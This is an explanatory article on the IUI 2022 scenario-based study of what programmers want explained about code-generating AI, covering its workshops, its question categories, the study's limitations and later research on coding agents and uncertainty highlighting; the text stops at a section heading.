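# Explainability of Generative AI for Code: The IUI 2022 Study by Jiao Sun, Q. Vera Liao, Michael Muller and Colleagues

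## What did the study ask, and how did it look for answers?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on helping people understand AI systems and their outputs. Researchers built most of its techniques for discriminative models, which output a decision or a score, such as a class label or a patient's risk of a disease. Generative models produce artifacts such as text or code, and in 2021 those that write code were just reaching working programmers. Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, asked what those programmers would need to understand about such a model to use it in their work. The team ran nine workshops with 43 people at a large technology company, showed them code that real models had written, and collected the questions they asked. It then tried out four rough ideas for features that might answer those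 questions. The paper appeared at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI) in Helsinki in March 2022.

### Why the existing explanations did not carry over

A common XAI technique explains a single prediction by listing the inputs that most influenced it. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) give the example of a model that predicts flu, with an explanation that names sneezing and headache as the symptoms behind the prediction. Other techniques look for the smallest change in the input that would flip the outcome, or fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, that roughly imitates the complicated one. These techniques work best when the inputs form a fixed list and the output is one value. A code model takes whatever its user types, such as a one-line comment or a half-finished function, and returns many lines that may vary in correctness, readability and speed,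 so it is hard to say what would count as the reason for its prediction.

Some earlier XAI work did address generative models. Work on disentanglement tries to arrange a model's internal dimensions so that each matches a factor a person would recognize. Other work gives people sliders to adjust those dimensions and see how the output changes. Sun and colleagues note that the users of such visual tools were often the model's own developers. Sliders would do little to help a programmer decide whether to keep a suggested line of code.

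The need was practical, because the tools often made mistakes. TransCoder, a research system that translates code between programming languages, got between 30% and 70% of its translations right, depending on the pair of languages. GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model, had just brought code completion and code generation from plain-language requests to ordinary developers. An earlier IBM study led by Justin Weisz had suggested that engineers might tolerate imperfect output. If so, they would rely on tools that were frequently wrong, and they would want a way to spot the errors.

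Weisz is also one of the seven authors of the 2022 paper. Jiao Sun, of the University of Southern California, led the study during an internship at IBM Research. Q. Vera Liao, the second author, had done much of the earlier work on explanation that the study builds on, and had moved to Microsoft by the time the paper came out. Michael Muller, the third author, holds a doctorate in cognitive psychology, worked at IBM Research from 1999 to 2025, and is now an independent researcher in human-centered AI. He also has a long record in participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it, and has served as technical program chair of the Participatory Design Conference. The workshop format shares much with that tradition, and Muller co-wrote the earlier papers behind two of the four proposed features. The findings are the work of the whole team, which also included Mayank Agarwal,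 Stephanie Houde and Kartik Talamadupula.

### Three lessons from human-centered XAI

The study belongs to human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI), the branch of XAI that starts from what particular people need to understand to reach their goals. The field's central idea, as Liao and Varshney (2022) describe it in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, is that the quality of an explanation depends on what the person receiving it already knows and wants to do. For example, a list of every number in a neural network would be completely transparent but useless to almost everyone.

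Sun and colleagues took three lessons from this work. One is that asking people "what would you like explained?" tends to presuppose an answer about algorithms, whereas the questions people ask about a system also cover its training data, its error rate and what it can and cannot do. The study therefore treats people's questions as expressions of their explainability needs.

Another lesson is that a useful answer doesn't have to explain how the model works. A designer of a clinical tool told Liao and colleagues that doctors disliked explanations of the system's own reasoning, which came across as "take it or leave it". The doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around the decision. Likewise, a programmer might benefit more from a plain statement of a model's limits, or a colleague's account of using it, than from a picture of its internals.

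The remaining lesson is that people's needs for explanation arise when they use a system for a particular task. One example from Liao's interviews is supply-chain software that predicts late deliveries. Users want to know why a delivery will be late because what they do next depends on the reason. A phone call may fix a small hitch, but nothing can be done about a storm. They would not ask this without a delivery and a deadline, so researchers who want to hear real questions have to put people in a situation where they would ask them.

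### Where the question method came from

Liao and colleagues started their XAI Question Bank by working out which user question each existing explanation algorithm could answer, then added questions about training data, output and performance. This gave nine categories, including How (the model's overall logic), Why (this prediction), Why not (a different one) and What if (the input changed). They then interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM about the questions that users of their products raised. The nine categories covered 124 of the 170 user questions collected. The researchers set aside 22 of the remaining 46 as too specific to one product. The other 24 showed gaps in the bank, such as questions about how a system changes over time and what other people's experience with it has been.

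Liao, Gruen and Miller acknowledge as a weakness that the bank's questions came from designers, all at one company, who spoke on behalf of users. The products were also mostly analytics and decision-support tools, so the categories might not fit a model that writes code.

A second source filled part of this gap. Brian Lim and Anind Dey had earlier crowdsourced questions about context-aware applications, meaning software that adapts to its user's situation, and sorted them into "intelligibility types". These included Input, the kinds of information a system can take in, and Control, the ways a user can adjust the system. In the Question Bank, "input" had meant training data, and Control had no category of its own. That makes sense for a tool that reads a patient's record and returns a risk score, because the user hardly chooses the input, whereas the user of a code generator writes a new input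 every time.

The procedure came from Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. Its four steps are to collect questions from users, sort and rank them, match the important kinds with techniques that could answer them, and design and test. The team applied it to a hospital system for predicting events such as unplanned admissions, and nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions, between three and twelve each. They also recommended using scenarios or rough prototypes when a system is so new that people struggle to think of questions, and they expected new categories of questions for AI systems that do something other than give predictions to a decision-maker. Code generation in 2021 was that new, and it produced code rather than predictions.

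The 2022 study carries out the first two steps of this procedure, using groups instead of individual interviews. It begins the third step by proposing features.

### Inside a workshop

Sun and colleagues used scenario-based design, a method in which people respond to a concrete story about someone using a system that may not exist yet. Rosson and Carroll write in *Scenario-based design* that scenarios let very different stakeholders talk quickly about how they might use a system and what worries them. The method suited generative AI for code because most software engineers had never used it. It also let participants ask for explanations that no current technique could provide.

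To choose which uses of code models to build scenarios around, the researchers first sent a recruiting survey to software engineers at the company. The 81 people who answered rated six candidates. The researchers dropped generating tests, writing documentation and repairing code, and held three workshops on each of the other three.

| Use case | What the model does | Example shown | Model | Participants |
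|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | Turns code in one language into another | Java program that converts integers to Roman numerals, translated into Python | TransCoder | 15 |
| Code autocompletion | Continues from comments and existing code | Counting prime numbers | Copilot | 14 |
| Natural language to code | Writes code from a plain-language request | Counting prime numbers | Copilot | 14 |

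The researchers wanted a realistic experience, so all the code they showed participants was real model output. This was sensible, because participants kept asking whether the examples reflected what the AI could really do. The prime-number problem came from Project CodeNet, a large collection of code samples. Fewer than half of the Python solutions submitted for it had passed, so it was hard enough that a programmer might want help.

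The Roman-numeral example was also useful because TransCoder's translation contained a subtle bug. The facilitator pointed it out while introducing the scenario, so that the group could react to a model they knew had made a mistake. The workshops therefore showed how people think about a fault they know of, but did not test whether they would have caught it themselves. One of the mock-ups also contained faulty code. It shows a function whose comment says it counts prime numbers, but the code only checks whether a single number is prime. Sun and colleagues describe a facilitator pointing out a fault only for translation, so the groups may have started with different ideas of how reliable the model was.

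Each session lasted 60 to 70 minutes and had three to six participants. Because of the pandemic, everyone joined by video and worked on Mural, an online whiteboard. The facilitator explained what generative AI for code is, asked for consent, started the recording and introduced Alex, a software engineer whose team has just received an AI system to support its work. In the story, Alex and his teammates may ask for more information about the system and for new functions. The facilitator then asked participants, "Put yourself in Alex's shoes, what does Alex want to know?"

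Participants had seven minutes to write as many questions as they could on virtual sticky notes. They worked alone at this stage, which produced many questions and kept the first confident speaker from setting the agenda. The group then sorted the notes into clusters while talking aloud, so people read one another's questions and asked what they meant. The facilitator picked one note to represent each cluster, and participants each cast up to three votes for the questions most in need of an answer and explained their choices. Liao's earlier method had relied on one-to-one interviews, and Sun and colleagues found that participants in the group version gave reasons without much prompting. The voting mainly served this discussion, since the paper ranks its 11 categories of question by how often people asked them.

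In the second half, the group looked at four design probes, which were deliberately incomplete designs meant to draw out reactions and ideas. The first was a documentation page for the model. The second marked lines of code where the model's uncertainty was high, the third showed which earlier text had influenced the output, and the fourth dealt with what Alex might learn from his colleagues' use of the tool. The researchers had adapted all four from work on discriminative models. They made the uncertainty and influence probes fairly concrete because techniques for both already existed, and left the other two open because nobody yet knew what such features should contain for a code model.

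That choice makes enthusiasm for different probes hard to compare, because a finished-looking mock-up invites comments on what it shows, while an almost blank one invites wishes. Two of the probes also drew on papers Muller had co-written, and the documentation probe drew on FactSheets, a format Houde had helped develop. Researchers usually build on their own work, and there is nothing improper about that. But people tend to be polite about a design when its makers are in the call, so mild approval in such a session deserves less weight than a specific complaint or an unprompted suggestion.

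### From sticky notes to categories

The workshops produced about 600 minutes of recordings. The team extracted 487 written messages and 249 transcript paragraphs related to explainability from the recordings and whiteboards. To analyze the questions, the researchers started with the definitions in the Question Bank and Lim and Dey's list, and looked for anything that fit neither.

Two researchers independently labelled 106 questions, compared their labels and settled on common codes. They then revised their coding separately and agreed on 66 of 71 items, or 93%. The paper does not explain the change from 106 to 71. After one more discussion, one of them coded the rest.

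The coders' 93% agreement is too high to be explained by chance. The most common category held about 16% of all questions, so two people assigning labels at random in the observed proportions would agree at most about one time in six. But the two coders had discussed their differences before they reached 93%, so the figure does not show that other researchers would have drawn the same categories from the same notes. Only one researcher coded the reactions to the four probes, in frequent discussion with the others, so the list of question types is better supported than the summary of what people thought of the features.

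### Who was in the room

The abstract refers to 43 software engineers, but only 17 had that job role. The others included nine researchers or scientists, nine data scientists and five software architects. This mismatch matters less because all of them could read the code. Everyone had at least a year of Python experience, and the translation groups also had a year of Java. But calling them all software engineers obscures differences in their concerns, such as those between a data scientist who writes analysis scripts and an engineer who maintains a product for ten years.

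The paper also gives correct counts of participants by country but the wrong percentages. It reports the 22 participants in the United States as 65% of the total and the 14 in India as 41%, which add up to more than 100%. The correct figures are 51% and 33%. Dividing by 34 instead of 43 produces the printed percentages, so somebody probably swapped the two digits.

The participants' experience with AI is the more serious concern. The researchers prioritized volunteers who had it, and 40 of the 43 participants had worked with AI in their jobs. In the hospital project, Liao and colleagues had seen that such experience affected the number and range of questions people asked. The participant they single out for extensive experience asked twelve, more than anyone else. In the code workshops, people with weaker programming skills generally asked fewer questions, and Sun and colleagues suspect that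 they found it harder to recognize or put into words what they did not understand. A sample of experienced people is therefore good for gathering a wide range of questions but a poor guide to what beginners need. If beginners didn't ask about training data, for instance, that would not show that training data is irrelevant to them.

When participants asked their questions probably shaped the results as well. Alex is new to the system, and the participants had watched it produce an example but had not used it themselves. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed said that users ask about a system's data and output mostly at the start, and ask Why questions after something surprising happens in daily use. A workshop about first use should therefore collect many questions about what the tool can do and comparatively few about why it did a particular thing, though this order might have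 been different if participants had already used Copilot for a month.

Even with these limits, the study can show that a need exists. If several experienced programmers in separate groups ask what form their input should take, that is enough to establish the need without a larger sample, and a designer who has ignored it has missed something. The percentages are less reliable because the participants read and built on one another's notes. The data therefore come from nine conversations, all within one company, more than from 43 independent people. The ranking of categories is best read as a rough order for this group at this stage of their acquaintance with the technology. With about 14 people per use case, differences between translation and autocompletion would be little more than anecdotes. Participants could say whether they liked the idea of the four features, but only an experiment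 in which people have real code to get right could show whether any of them helps a programmer understand a model or catch a bug.

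## What did engineers want to understand about code-generating models?

The workshop participants most often asked what input the model could take, what output it would produce and how it got from one to the other. Sun and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 categories. The table starts with the most frequent categories and marks those missing from the XAI Question Bank, a 2020 list of questions about AI that supports decisions.

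| Category | What people want to know | Question from the workshops | In the Question Bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What the model can take in, and what makes a good request | "How specific does the input need to be to get a good output?" | No |
| Output | What the model can produce, and what that code will be like | "Will this produce idiomatic Python code, or a 1:1 translation?" | Yes |
| How (global) | How the model works overall | "How exactly does it generate code?" | Yes |
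| Performance | How good the code is, and how fast the model runs | "How correct is the translation guaranteed to be?" | Yes |
| How to | How to change a request to get a better result | "How can I get the AI to write more efficient code?" | Yes |
| Control | Which settings or preferences the user can choose | "Can I tune the translation?" | No |
| Why / Why not | Why the model gave this output, or failed to give the expected one | "Why didn't my input work?" | Yes |
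| Data | What the model learned from, and where that material came from | "What data was this trained on?" | Yes, under the name "Input" |
| System Requirements and Impact | What the tool needs, where people may use it and what effects it has | "What is the energy consumption for using the model?" | No |
| Limitations | What the model cannot do | "What scenarios does it cover or not cover?" | No |
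| What if | What would happen with a different or hypothetical input | "What to return if the input is invalid?" | Yes |

About 16% of the questions were about input. Participants asked which programming languages and data types the model could handle, and how to write the input. One group wondered whether Alex, the engineer in the scenario, should write small functions that are easy to name or long documentation for complicated ones. Questions about performance covered correctness, how much time and memory the generated code would use, and how easy it would be to understand and test.

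The Input and How to categories are hard to tell apart. The researchers put the question of how specific a request must be under Input, but they put a very similar question, about specifying a problem better to improve the output, under How to. Other researchers might have merged the two categories. Input was already the largest, so the merged category would have had a bigger lead. The finding that people wanted to know how to write a good request is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of the categories.

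Some How questions showed that participants were guessing at how the model worked. One group asked whether it pulled code from websites or used GANs, a technique best known for generating images. Copilot's model instead wrote code by repeatedly predicting the next token, often a word, part of a word or a symbol. Sun and colleagues suggest that explanations may have to start with a basic overview of how the model works.

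### One faulty function, several questions

The mock-up function that should count prime numbers illustrates the purpose of these questions. It actually checks whether a single number is prime. It takes one number, divides it by every smaller whole number starting from 2, and counts the exact divisors. If it finds none, it prints that the number is prime. Given 10, it finds the divisors 2 and 5 and prints "The number is not prime", but a user who wanted to know how many primes there are up to 10 should get the answer four.

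Alex might begin with a Why question, as one group did: "Why did the AI think the code satisfied the requirement?" He may not get a complete answer, but part of the reason may be that the comment doesn't specify which primes to count. It could mean all the primes up to the number, or the primes among several numbers that the user types in. If he then learns from Input and How to questions that the model needs an explicit range, he can rewrite the comment and try again.

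If he asks a How question and learns that the model predicts likely text without running the result, he has a reason to test the function himself. A single test with the input 10 would expose the fault. He could also ask an Output question, such as whether the tool can generate tests, to find out whether he has to write that test by hand.

Alex could find more bugs by asking What if questions. If someone enters 1, the function has no divisors to try and wrongly prints that 1 is prime. If someone types a word instead of a number, it crashes. The function is also slow. It performs about a million divisions to confirm that a number near one million is prime, although it could stop at the square root, after about a thousand. Alex could discover this by asking a Performance question about efficiency, and he could ask a Control question to find out whether he can set a standing preference for faster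 code. If he asked about Limitations and learned that the model sometimes writes a familiar function in place of the one requested, he would know to compare each suggestion with its comment.

Answers about a model's training data or hardware would not help an engineer fix a particular function, but they might determine whether the team can use the tool.

### Why four categories were missing from the Question Bank

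Lim and Dey's older list already had Input and Control, so only System Requirements and Impact, and Limitations, were new to both schemes.

Questions about input were missing because users of decision-support tools rarely write the input themselves. Control matters more for a code generator because many different programs can solve the same problem. These programs may differ in style, speed and the libraries they use, and a team may have good reasons to prefer one.

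Under System Requirements and Impact, participants asked about hardware, software dependencies and compatible development environments. Engineers would ask these questions about almost any new tool, so this category probably has more to do with the participants' profession than with generative AI.

The Limitations category is less convincing as a new need. Sun and colleagues suggest that these questions arose because a code generator's possible inputs and outputs are so varied that its boundaries are hard to see. That is plausible, but the designers in the 2020 study had also said that explaining performance was meant to show users a system's limitations. Liao and colleagues put questions about the kinds of mistakes a system makes under Performance, and those about the scope of its abilities under Output. They also noted that some users wanted to know how they could change a system, which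 is similar to Control.

The Question Bank also has gaps outside code generation. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) describes a study in which users of another AI system repeatedly raised needs the bank did not cover.

### Usable answers or model internals?

Sun and colleagues infer from the list a mismatch between research and users' needs. Technical work on explaining generative models had concentrated on their internal representations, the numbers in which a model encodes what it has learned, while the participants asked about inputs, outputs and the process as a whole. The researchers argue that users wanted an "actionable" understanding, one that helps them get better code and work more productively.

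The paper overstates how concentrated the questions were when it describes participants' needs as focused "overwhelmingly" on input, output and global explanations. Input was the largest category at about 16%, so the top three together cannot have made up much more than 48% of the questions. It is safer to say that answers to most of the published example questions would help someone decide what to type, whether to accept the result or what to check.

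Research on model internals can still be useful despite this mismatch. A few participants wanted details of the model's logic, and a trustworthy answer to a Why question may depend on methods for examining the model's internals, even if the user only reads a sentence in plain English. Sun and colleagues say that giving a global explanation of a generative model is an open technical challenge. A fairer criticism is that researchers had turned little of this work into something a programmer could use.

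How often participants asked a type of question is also a poor measure of its importance, and the paper doesn't report how their votes were distributed across the categories. The question of whether a company may use the tool in a closed-source project belongs to one of the least common categories, but if the answer is no, all the other questions are irrelevant.

The earlier study suggests how much the order can vary. Its designers often ranked Why and Why not at the top and repeatedly put Performance at the bottom, while in the code workshops Performance came fourth and Why/Why not seventh. Some of this difference must come from comparing designers' rankings with counts of users' own questions, and some probably comes from the workshops' focus on first use, which favors questions about what a tool accepts. The focus on first use can't explain everything, though, because the designers also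 expected questions about training data to come early, and Data was only eighth in the workshops.

P7, a software engineer in a natural-language workshop, doubted whether users should have to learn all this. P7 pointed out that Alex would have to study the tool's uses and how to structure his requests, then asked, "how is it kind of different than just learning an actual language?"

This is a serious objection to a tool that is supposed to let people program in ordinary English. A programming language has published rules that a programmer can learn once and rely on, while advice on phrasing a request only makes a good result more likely. The objection is weaker for people who already program, because a rough request may still give them a useful draft in seconds. It is strongest for beginners, who would have to learn how to phrase requests and would still be unable to check the result.

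Sun and colleagues concede that explanation alone may not solve the problem if the technology isn't ready, and they urge developers to avoid uses that nobody has validated. In the prime-number example, a perfect explanation of the function's behavior would save Alex some time, but the function still wouldn't count primes.

### From suggested lines to finished tasks

In 2021, Copilot suggested code that a programmer could read on the spot. Since then, many developers have moved to coding agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running tools. It is hard to trace exactly how users' questions have changed. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 surveys of people using AI coding assistants. They found only one that asked what developers expected of the tools,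 and a notable lack of work on agents. The later evidence therefore comes from studies that asked people about their uses, wishes and worries, which are not the same as the questions they would write on a sticky note.

Weisz, Kumar, Muller and colleagues at IBM surveyed 669 users of watsonx Code Assistant, a tool that could both write and explain code, for *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2025). In the previous two weeks, 71.9% of respondents said they had used it to explain code and 68.5% to answer general programming questions, but only 55.6% to generate code. One respondent used it mainly to understand code that colleagues had written and to find out why the respondent's own code wasn't working.

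The 2022 workshops were unlikely to reveal an interest in having the model explain existing code, because all six candidate uses in the recruiting survey had it produce or repair something. The percentages may partly reflect the sample, since most respondents were in a training program for the tool. Still, the study shows that many programmers wanted help understanding the AI and also wanted the AI to help them understand their code.

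Users still have questions about how AI systems work. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people four information-seeking tasks with Gent, an agentic chatbot that displays its actions, its reasons for them and its sources. Participants still wanted to know more about how it reached its answers. In a summary of her research, Brachman says that many users also wanted to know about its capabilities and limitations, which correspond to Output and Limitations in the 2022 list.

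Like the workshop participants who guessed at websites and GANs, Gent's users only partly understood the system. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), an article about the study, reports that 17 of the 24 talked about its search abilities and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Sixteen wanted more detail about its logic, but only 11 of them opened the available details. This is another reason not to treat requests for an explanation as a measure of its use. Gent searched for information rather than writing code, so the study is only indirect evidence about programmers.

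Programmers seem to have become more interested in why a model does what it does. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) studied people working with the agent OpenHands and found that users could struggle to understand why it had made particular changes when it edited several files at once. *Extending the UXR Point of View Playbook* (Kianfar, 2026) describes a survey at Google that asked 134 developers what they wanted from a coding agent. Understanding its decisions and seeing its actions were among the top requests, though the paper gives no percentages. Many agents now try to meet this demand by displaying chain-of-thought messages, the written reasoning that appears beside an answer.

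None of the 11 categories clearly covers the wish to see an agent's actions. In the workshops, the model's whole output was on the screen, so nobody needed to ask what else it had done. An agent may also read a password file or delete data, and the finished code may not show it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked users of coding agents what would persuade them to grant more autonomy. Of 175 usable responses, 35% asked for agents that show what they do and why, 34% wanted limits such as permissions and approval checkpoints, and 19% wanted ways to contain or undo mistakes. The requests for limits extend the old Control category, which covered preferences about code, to what the agent is allowed to do.

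Even so, reliability was the most common request, appearing in 66% of the responses. When developers were asked separately for the one thing they would fix or add, 60% of usable answers concerned reliability and only 13% concerned seeing or understanding what the agent does. These figures support the 2022 team's concession. People want to see what an agent is doing before they give it more freedom, but reliability matters more to them.

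Developers who use agents still have a version of P7's complaint. In the same survey, 65% of respondents had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 38% chose to work without one when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. One developer complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". But 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Users who can expect a clarifying question have less need to learn the perfect phrasing in advance, which shifts some of the burden P7 objected to onto the agent. For the prime-number function, the agent could ask which primes Alex wants to count.

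Another new concern is whether programmers understand their own code. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents before designing one that adjusts how often it checks in. Twelve worried that they were losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. This is a small group, but Wu and colleagues found related problems among their 203 respondents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. The 11 categories from 2022 are all about the AI system, so a developer could have good answers to the questions in every category and still not know how their own product works.

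Developers disagree about how much of this knowledge they need. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the accounts of four practitioners, one of whom, Steinberger, does not read the code. He writes that he knows where the components are and how the system fits together, and that this is usually enough.

That may work for a developer who maintains a clear understanding of the design, but not all do. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One participant's code passed 112 of the 136 automated tests, well above the median of 66. Asked afterwards to explain the solution, the developer answered, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another participant's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer could explain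 it well. With ten people, the study can't show how common either case is, but it does show that a developer can now deliver a largely working feature without being able to explain it. Whoever has to fix that feature later may have to start by working out what it does.

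## Do uncertainty highlights, attention displays and written reasoning help programmers?

Highlighting the parts of generated code that need changing can help programmers repair it faster, but a model's own probabilities don't predict those parts well. Programmers tend to read an agent's written reasoning only after something has gone wrong, and that reasoning doesn't reliably show how the agent reached its answer.

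### A wavy underline

The uncertainty mock-up in the 2022 workshops used a wavy underline, like a spell-checker's, to mark any line where the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Participants said this would draw their attention to code that might be poor, but they also wanted help once they looked at it.

Some participants asked to see the alternatives the model had considered. P63 reasoned that if the top suggestion was wrong, one of the top five might be right. Others wanted to know why the model was uncertain. P71 suggested repeating the original request so that the user could compare it with the code, or having the model describe in words what the code did. P71 also wanted green, yellow and red zones to show what to fix first. Several participants asked what the uncertainty was about, since code can be correct but slow.

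Participants often wanted the tool to wait for their input, for example by showing a "did you mean" prompt or letting them type the translation they preferred. One participant, P81, wanted to run only the doubtful piece of code, as programmers do in a Jupyter notebook, before deciding whether to keep it.

These requests show how little information an underline gives. An underline in the prime-counting function could not have shown Alex that the code solved a different problem from the one in the comment, but P71's reminder of the original request might have.

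### Turning token probabilities into a score for a line

A language model gives each token it writes a generation probability, based on its input and the tokens before it. To underline a whole line, a tool has to combine these numbers. Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation*, tried two ways of doing so:

- Joint uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)
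- Weakest-token uncertainty = 1 − the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

Two invented lines show how the measures differ.

| Invented line | Joint uncertainty | Weakest-token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Twenty tokens, each with probability 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

The joint measure penalizes length because every token with a probability below 1 shrinks the product, so it gives the lines nearly the same score even though the long one contains no doubtful token. The weakest-token measure avoids this but uses only one token's probability, so a line with five doubtful tokens can score the same as a line with one.

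Agarwal and colleagues used TransCoder to translate 400 Java programs into Python, then checked the translations with a linter, a tool that flags likely errors and breaches of coding conventions without running the program. Both measures correlated only negligibly with the problems the linter flagged. The largest coefficient was 0.112, between joint uncertainty and undefined variables, so uncertainty accounted for just over 1% of the variation in whether a line had that error.

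Lint errors are an imperfect test, because linters flag overlong lines and can miss code that runs but computes the wrong thing. But the team's interviews with 11 software professionals also raised concerns about showing low-confidence tokens in red. One participant said of a highlighted assignment, "I would write that line of code with 100% confidence." Others wondered why the tool had marked brackets, quotation marks and comments.

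Sun and colleagues took the idea of line-level confidence from this work, which five of the seven had co-written. Its results gave them little reason to expect the underlines to appear in the right places.

### Do highlights help people fix code?

The key early experiment, which Liao also worked on, came a year after the workshops. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and limited each task to ten minutes.

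To find the likely edits, they had asked nine other programmers to repair the same solutions, with six people working on each. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. They set the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 203 characters for likely edits and 205 for low probability.

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Likely edits |
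|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Attempts that reached the time limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave programmers no benefit over plain code. They worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted, but the gain in speed over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). Accuracy did not differ significantly. The time limit probably hid part of the effect on speed, because the researchers counted everyone who ran out of time as taking ten minutes.

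A low-probability token isn't necessarily wrong, because there may be several good ways to continue the code. Suppose a model is naming a new variable and gives "count", "total", "result" and "n" a probability of 25% each. Any of them would work, but the tool would highlight whichever one the model chose, because 25% is below the study's threshold of 69.4%. A model can also give a high probability to familiar code that is wrong for the task. In the experiment, probability highlights often fell on the start of a loop or a comparison operator and missed several obvious errors.

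Participants seem to have noticed the difference between the two kinds of highlight. They left tokens marked as likely edits unchanged 35% of the time, compared with 54% when the same tokens weren't highlighted. Highlighting improbable tokens barely changed what people did, since they left them unchanged 74% of the time with highlighting and 77% without it. One participant said there were so many of these highlights that they were "noise".

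The experiment identified likely edits from the work of people who had already repaired the same code. It therefore shows what well-placed highlights might achieve, but not how to place them in new code, where no such repairs exist. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest learning where to place them from records of how programmers edit suggestions in everyday use.

Good highlights may also create false confidence. In one task, Codex's function converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. The likely-edit highlight marked exactly that zero, and deleting it made the function pass every unit test, though it still failed in one untested case. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the incomplete fix. A similar share did so in the other conditions, but those with the highlight submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average. With so few people, this is only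 weak evidence that highlights can discourage further checking.

### Better estimates and better uses for them

Later researchers have tried to predict faulty lines without a correct solution to compare against. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) wanted calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the lines given a 30% chance of needing a change, about 30% should need one. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model solve programming problems, then used stronger models to find the smallest repair that passed the tests. They counted the lines changed in the repair as faulty.

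They compared each method with a baseline that gives every line the same probability of being faulty, equal to the overall share of faulty lines. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the line is faulty and 0 if not, so lower is better. In an invented example where 20% of lines are faulty, the baseline would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A method that scored 0.13 would have a skill of (0.16 − 0.13) / 0.16, or about 0.19. Zero skill means the method did no better than the baseline, and negative skill means it did worse.

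On GPT-4o's code, the weakest-token measure had a skill of −0.34, and rescaling the probabilities to fit the observed results raised it only to 0.03. A probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside a language model, reached 0.17 before rescaling and 0.19 after. It read the code through a separate, much smaller model, without access to GPT-4o's internals. But when Gros and Devanbu trained the probe only on other kinds of problems and tested it on functions from real GitHub projects, its skill fell to 0.06, or 0.08 after rescaling. A tool built this way would probably need training examples that resemble its users' code.

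Two studies from 2026 also look for uncertainty within an answer. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* reports that, across 14 models, fine-grained scores were better calibrated than a single score for the whole output. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* explains that locating faults is much harder than judging a whole response because a method has to pick out a few bad lines among many good ones.

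Even when uncertainty is estimated well, programmers need to know what to do about it. In the 2023 experiment, people rated even the likely-edit highlights about neutral in usefulness, and one complained of not knowing whether to delete the marked code or add to it. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HILDE*, describe a completion tool that combines highlights with alternatives and explanations, both of which participants in the 2022 study had requested. Clicking a highlighted token shows other ways the model could have continued, each with a short note on what would change. A second language model rates how much each alternative matters, so the tool gives more weight to a choice between password-hashing methods than to one between variable names.

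Eighteen people, 16 of them students, used HiLDe and an ordinary assistant for security-related tasks. Their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, an average of 2.67 instead of 3.89. The ordinary assistant also offered up to five alternative completions, so having options was evidently not enough to make the code as secure. Participants found those options too similar or struggled to see how they differed. With HiLDe, they spent about twice as long considering a suggestion before accepting it, which is reasonable when a mistake could expose users' passwords. The researchers chose tasks likely to produce insecure code, so the benefit may be smaller in routine work.

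HiLDe also did not lead participants to every security problem. One task required checking that a file was inside a permitted folder, and no one using HiLDe guarded against symbolic links, which can make a file outside the folder appear to be inside it. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed this problem after consulting outside documentation.

A model could also use its own uncertainty to decide when to rewrite code before anyone sees it. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*. Rewriting whenever estimated uncertainty was high reduced accuracy in five of six configurations, by 3 to 10 percentage points, because it often replaced correct code with incorrect code. Rewriting until the code passed its tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. That gain is to be expected, because the study defined correct code as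 code that passes tests, and larger models may judge their own work better. Still, the result supports P81's request to run doubtful code, since a test gives information that the model's confidence does not.

### Showing what the model drew on

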